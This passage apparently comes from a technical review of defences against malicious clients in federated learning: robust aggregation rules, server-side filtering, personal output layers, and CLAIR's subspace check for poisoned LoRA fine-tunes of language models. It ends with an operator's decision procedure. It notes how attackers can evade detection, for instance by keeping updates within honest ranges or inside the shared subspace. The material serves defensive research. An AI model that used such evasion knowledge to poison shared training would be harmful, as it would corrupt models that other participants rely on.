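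Mixing did much worse on CIFAR-10. Ergisi and colleagues combined it with the trimmed mean for 20 clients at α = 0.1, against attackers who all shifted their updates in the same way while staying within the range of honest updates. Accuracy was 52.8% when 10% of clients were attackers, 31.7% at 20% and 15.6% at 30%. Their method, PRODIGY, gives less weight to clients whose nearest neighbours are suspiciously similar, and it reached 61.9% accuracy with 30% attackers. But when attackers reversed their updates instead, PRODIGY did worse than mixing with the trimmed mean at all three attacker fractions. Its advantage depends on colluding attackers sending nearly identical updates.

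### Combining updates without identifying attackers

The operator can also stop removing clients and rely on robust aggregation alone. This requires only an upper limit on the number of attackers, and honest clients with unusual data no longer risk being removed. The server can still compute the spectrum and record scores for someone to investigate. Some error will remain under any rule, and in the worst case its square is at least proportional to ελ₁.

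In theory, the trimmed mean is the best of the standard rules when attackers are rare. Up to constant factors, *Fixing by Mixing* gives it a κ of 0.06 with 5 attackers among 100 clients, and about 1.1 for the geometric median, the coordinate-wise median and Krum. Only the trimmed mean's κ falls to zero as attackers disappear. In the SpectralKrum comparison, however, the geometric median was slightly more accurate overall, so an operator should test both.

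The same test should include plain averaging. When clients used momentum and attackers reversed their updates, plain averaging beat every defence that Ergisi and colleagues tried on uneven data, including PRODIGY. They suggest this is because averaging favours no direction, while the defences sometimes mistook malicious updates for honest ones. But very large malicious updates reduced the accuracy of plain averaging to that of random guessing, so it is safe only if something else limits their effect.

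### Adding a small dataset on the server

Mai, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Robustness of Federated Learning via Server Learning*, use a small server dataset both to filter updates and to train the model. In each round, the server gives client i's update uᵢ the score

−⟨uᵢ, g₀⟩ − ρ‖uᵢ‖²,

where g₀ is the gradient on the server's data and ρ is 0.1. The score estimates how much the update would reduce the error on that data, with a penalty for length. The server drops the half of the clients with the lowest scores, takes the geometric median of the rest and clips its length. It then trains the resulting model briefly on its own data.

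The server's 900 examples were deliberately poor. For EMNIST, which contains handwritten letters and digits in 45 classes, the server had computer-generated characters in a cursive font, with only one case of each letter. For CIFAR-10, it had photographs from STL-10, which lacks CIFAR-10's frog class. A model trained on the server's data alone reached only about 22% accuracy on either task. Mai and colleagues expect such data to help if it differs less from the clients' combined data than the clients' datasets differ from one another.

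The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 1,000 clients, 20 sampled in each round, and α = 0.1. Half of the attackers reversed their updates and the other half trained on wrong labels.

| Method | No attackers | 30% attackers | 60% attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric median | 71.4% | 61.4% | 11.8% |
| With filter | 67.4% | 52.0% | 11.8% |
| With server training | 71.1% | 61.5% | 12.6% |
| With filter and server training | 67.8% | 64.7% | 44.6% |

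The combination can work with a malicious majority because the server can use its own data to choose between groups of clients. With 60% attackers, a typical sample contains 12 attackers and 8 honest clients. If the filter dropped the ten worst attackers, honest clients would outnumber the remaining attackers 8 to 2, and the geometric median could work again. On EMNIST at α = 0.1 with 60% attackers, the combination reached 77.3%, compared with 4.8% for the geometric median alone.

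When there are no attackers, dropping half of the sample gives a 50% false positive rate, which lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 3.6 points. The filter alone also did harm when 30% of clients were attackers. Mai and colleagues explain that the geometric median already tolerates a malicious minority, so the filter mostly removed useful honest updates.

A fixed threshold can stop learning entirely, even when there are no attackers. One experiment used a filter that rejected every update pointing away from the server's own descent direction. In one EMNIST setting without attackers, server training moved the model to a point where the filter rejected all the sampled clients, and accuracy was 61.1% instead of 85.5%.

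These results show that crude server data can help against two fairly simple attacks. They do not cover attackers whose updates stay within the range of honest clients' updates, and the method has no theoretical guarantee. The paper reports only overall accuracy, which would not reveal whether the filter rejected clients whose data was mostly frog images.

### Letting clients keep their own output layers

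Another approach reduces the disagreement between honest clients by letting them use different models. Suppose one honest client's data follow y = 2x and another's follow y = −2x, with x² averaging 1. If they share a single weight w, their mean squared errors are (w − 2)² and (w + 2)². The average of these errors is lowest at w = 0, where the clients' gradients are −4 and 4. The variance of the honest gradients is then 16, and further training doesn't reduce it. If the clients instead share a feature bx and each multiplies it by a private number, both can fit their data exactly, and both gradients for b are then zero.

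*Byzantine-Robust Federated Representation Learning* (Toso, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to neural networks. Clients share the layers that turn an input into features, and each keeps a personal output layer. In each round, a client fits its output layer to its own data, then computes a gradient for the shared layers on a fresh batch. The server combines only these shared-layer gradients, using momentum and a robust aggregation rule.

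The gradient for the shared layers depends on the client's prediction errors. As the features improve, each personal output layer can fit its client's data better, so the errors shrink towards random noise and honest gradients become more alike. Toso and colleagues prove that data heterogeneity leaves no permanent error. The other error terms shrink with more rounds or more data per client.

This approach avoids the earlier lower bounds by adding assumptions. All honest clients must share the same features, and each client's labels must be a linear function of those features plus noise. Training must start near the right features, clients must fit their output layers exactly, and the attacker fraction must be small enough. The proof also needs a lot of data. One error term is of order κσ²p/τ, where σ² is the label noise, p is the number of shared weights and τ is the number of examples in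 a client's batch. With a million shared weights and 500 examples, p/τ is 2,000, so the guarantee is of little use for a large network.

The experiments combined nearest-neighbour mixing with either Krum or the trimmed mean. Each round had 50 honest and 5 Byzantine clients. When attackers copied an honest client, personal output layers raised accuracy with Krum from 46.4% to 88.5% on CIFAR-10 and from 70.3% to 92.4% on FEMNIST. Results were similar with the trimmed mean.

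The CIFAR-10 gain overstates the improvement in robustness. Each client held only two classes, and accuracy was measured on clients' local test data. A personal output layer therefore only had to distinguish two classes, where guessing is right about half the time, while the shared model had to distinguish ten. A test on exam scores from 139 schools is a better measure of the benefit because every client predicts the same kind of quantity. With 20 honest and 5 Byzantine schools per round, personal output layers reduced the squared error by 3.5% to 17.7%.

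The operator also gives up having one finished model for everyone. A new hospital would need labelled data to fit its own output layer before it could use the shared features. The main benefit for a spectral detector is that λ₁ should fall during training, leaving attackers less room to hide, although Toso and colleagues did not test a detector.

### Looking for a shared subspace in fine-tuned language models

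CLAIR, He and colleagues' method for LoRA fine-tuning, also lets clients keep different models, but it is designed to identify contaminated clients. Client k's weight matrix is W₀ + BₖAₖ, where W₀ is the original model's matrix, so subtracting one client's matrix from another's cancels W₀. If both clients are honest and share the same A, the difference is (Bⱼ − Bₖ)A, whose rows all lie in the small subspace spanned by the rows of A. If either client is contaminated, the difference should have a part outside that subspace.

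The server does the following:

1. Compute the difference between every pair of clients' matrices.
2. Split the stacked differences into a low-rank part, which gives an estimate of the shared subspace, and a part concentrated in a few pairs.
3. Measure how much of each difference lies outside the estimated subspace.
4. Keep a client if this amount is small for at least half of its pairs.

Nine honest clients and one contaminated client form 45 pairs. Each honest client should match the other eight honest clients, and the contaminated client should match none.

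The method assumes honest clients are a majority, although this can be relaxed if contaminated clients differ enough from one another. Besides sharing a row space, honest clients must have sufficiently different B matrices, because identical ones would cancel and leave no information about A. Every contaminated client must also differ from every honest one outside the shared subspace by more than the estimation error, so an attacker whose change stays inside the subspace would pass the check.

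He and colleagues tested CLAIR on a two-layer transformer that had to continue a repeated sequence of letters. CLAIR identified the one contaminated client among ten, both when honest clients had the same task and when their letter frequencies and sequence lengths differed. The contaminated client had trained on a mismatched copying task and was not trying to evade detection. The detection threshold was 0.5 in the first setting and 0.01 in the second. A real operator would have to choose the threshold without knowing which clients were contaminated.

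CLAIR helped mainly by avoiding bad collaboration. When honest clients had identical tasks, its accuracy was 78.5%, compared with 62.9% for averaging all clients and 78.3% for clients training alone. When their tasks differed, accuracy was 77.9% with CLAIR, 76.0% with averaging and 77.8% with training alone.

The test succeeded even though the experiment was far from meeting the conditions of the recovery theorem. For changes of rank 3, as in the experiment, the theorem requires that fewer than 1 in 48 pairs of clients include a contaminated one. With one contaminated client among ten, 9 of the 45 pairs include it, and meeting the condition would take at least 97 clients with only one contaminated. The condition is probably much stricter than necessary, but the theorem cannot explain why the method worked here.

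In simulations with linear models, random changes contaminated 40% of clients. CLAIR found at least 99% of the contaminated clients when the weight matrices were 10 × 10 or 20 × 20, but only 75% to 80% when they were 50 × 50. Nearly all the errors at 50 × 50 were contaminated clients that CLAIR missed. These tests don't show whether CLAIR would work on language models, whose weight matrices have thousands of rows and columns, or against attackers who know how it works.

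### Choosing what to do

The choice depends on the top honest variance λ₁, the attacker fraction ε, and δ, the largest change in the average that the operator can tolerate. Attackers can hide a change of up to √(ελ₁), so λ₁ should be below δ²/ε for spectral detection to be worthwhile. The lower bound for robust rules gives a higher limit, 4δ²(1 − 2ε)/ε. Above this limit, no rule can guarantee an error of at most δ from the updates alone. The table gives both limits for δ = 0.3.

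| Attacker fraction ε | Highest λ₁ for spectral detection | Highest λ₁ for any robust rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.80 | 6.48 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 2.88 |
| 0.2 | 0.45 | 1.08 |
| 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.48 |

Both limits are optimistic, since actual filters and robust rules have weaker guarantees. An operator can use them as follows:

1. Set δ for a single round, allowing for attackers who repeat the same shift in every round. Set ε to an upper limit.
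2. Estimate λ₁ from audited clients or a realistic simulation, and repeat the estimate as training proceeds. If no credible estimate is possible, skip spectral removal and go to step 4.
3. If λ₁ is below the first limit, use an iterative spectral filter with a measured variance bound. If sampling noise would hide a shift of δ/ε, use larger batches or momentum first.
4. If λ₁ is between the limits, or unknown, keep all clients and use robust aggregation. Test the trimmed mean and geometric median with and without nearest-neighbour mixing, and compare them with plain averaging.
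5. If λ₁ is above the second limit, change the conditions. Identity checks can lower ε, and personal output layers can lower λ₁. Server data can help if they cover the honest minorities. With λ₁ = 2 and ε = 0.2, for example, no rule can guarantee δ = 0.3, but halving ε would make robust aggregation worth trying.
6. If none of this is possible, either accept a larger δ or train separate models for groups whose differences have a known cause, such as hospitals with different scanners.
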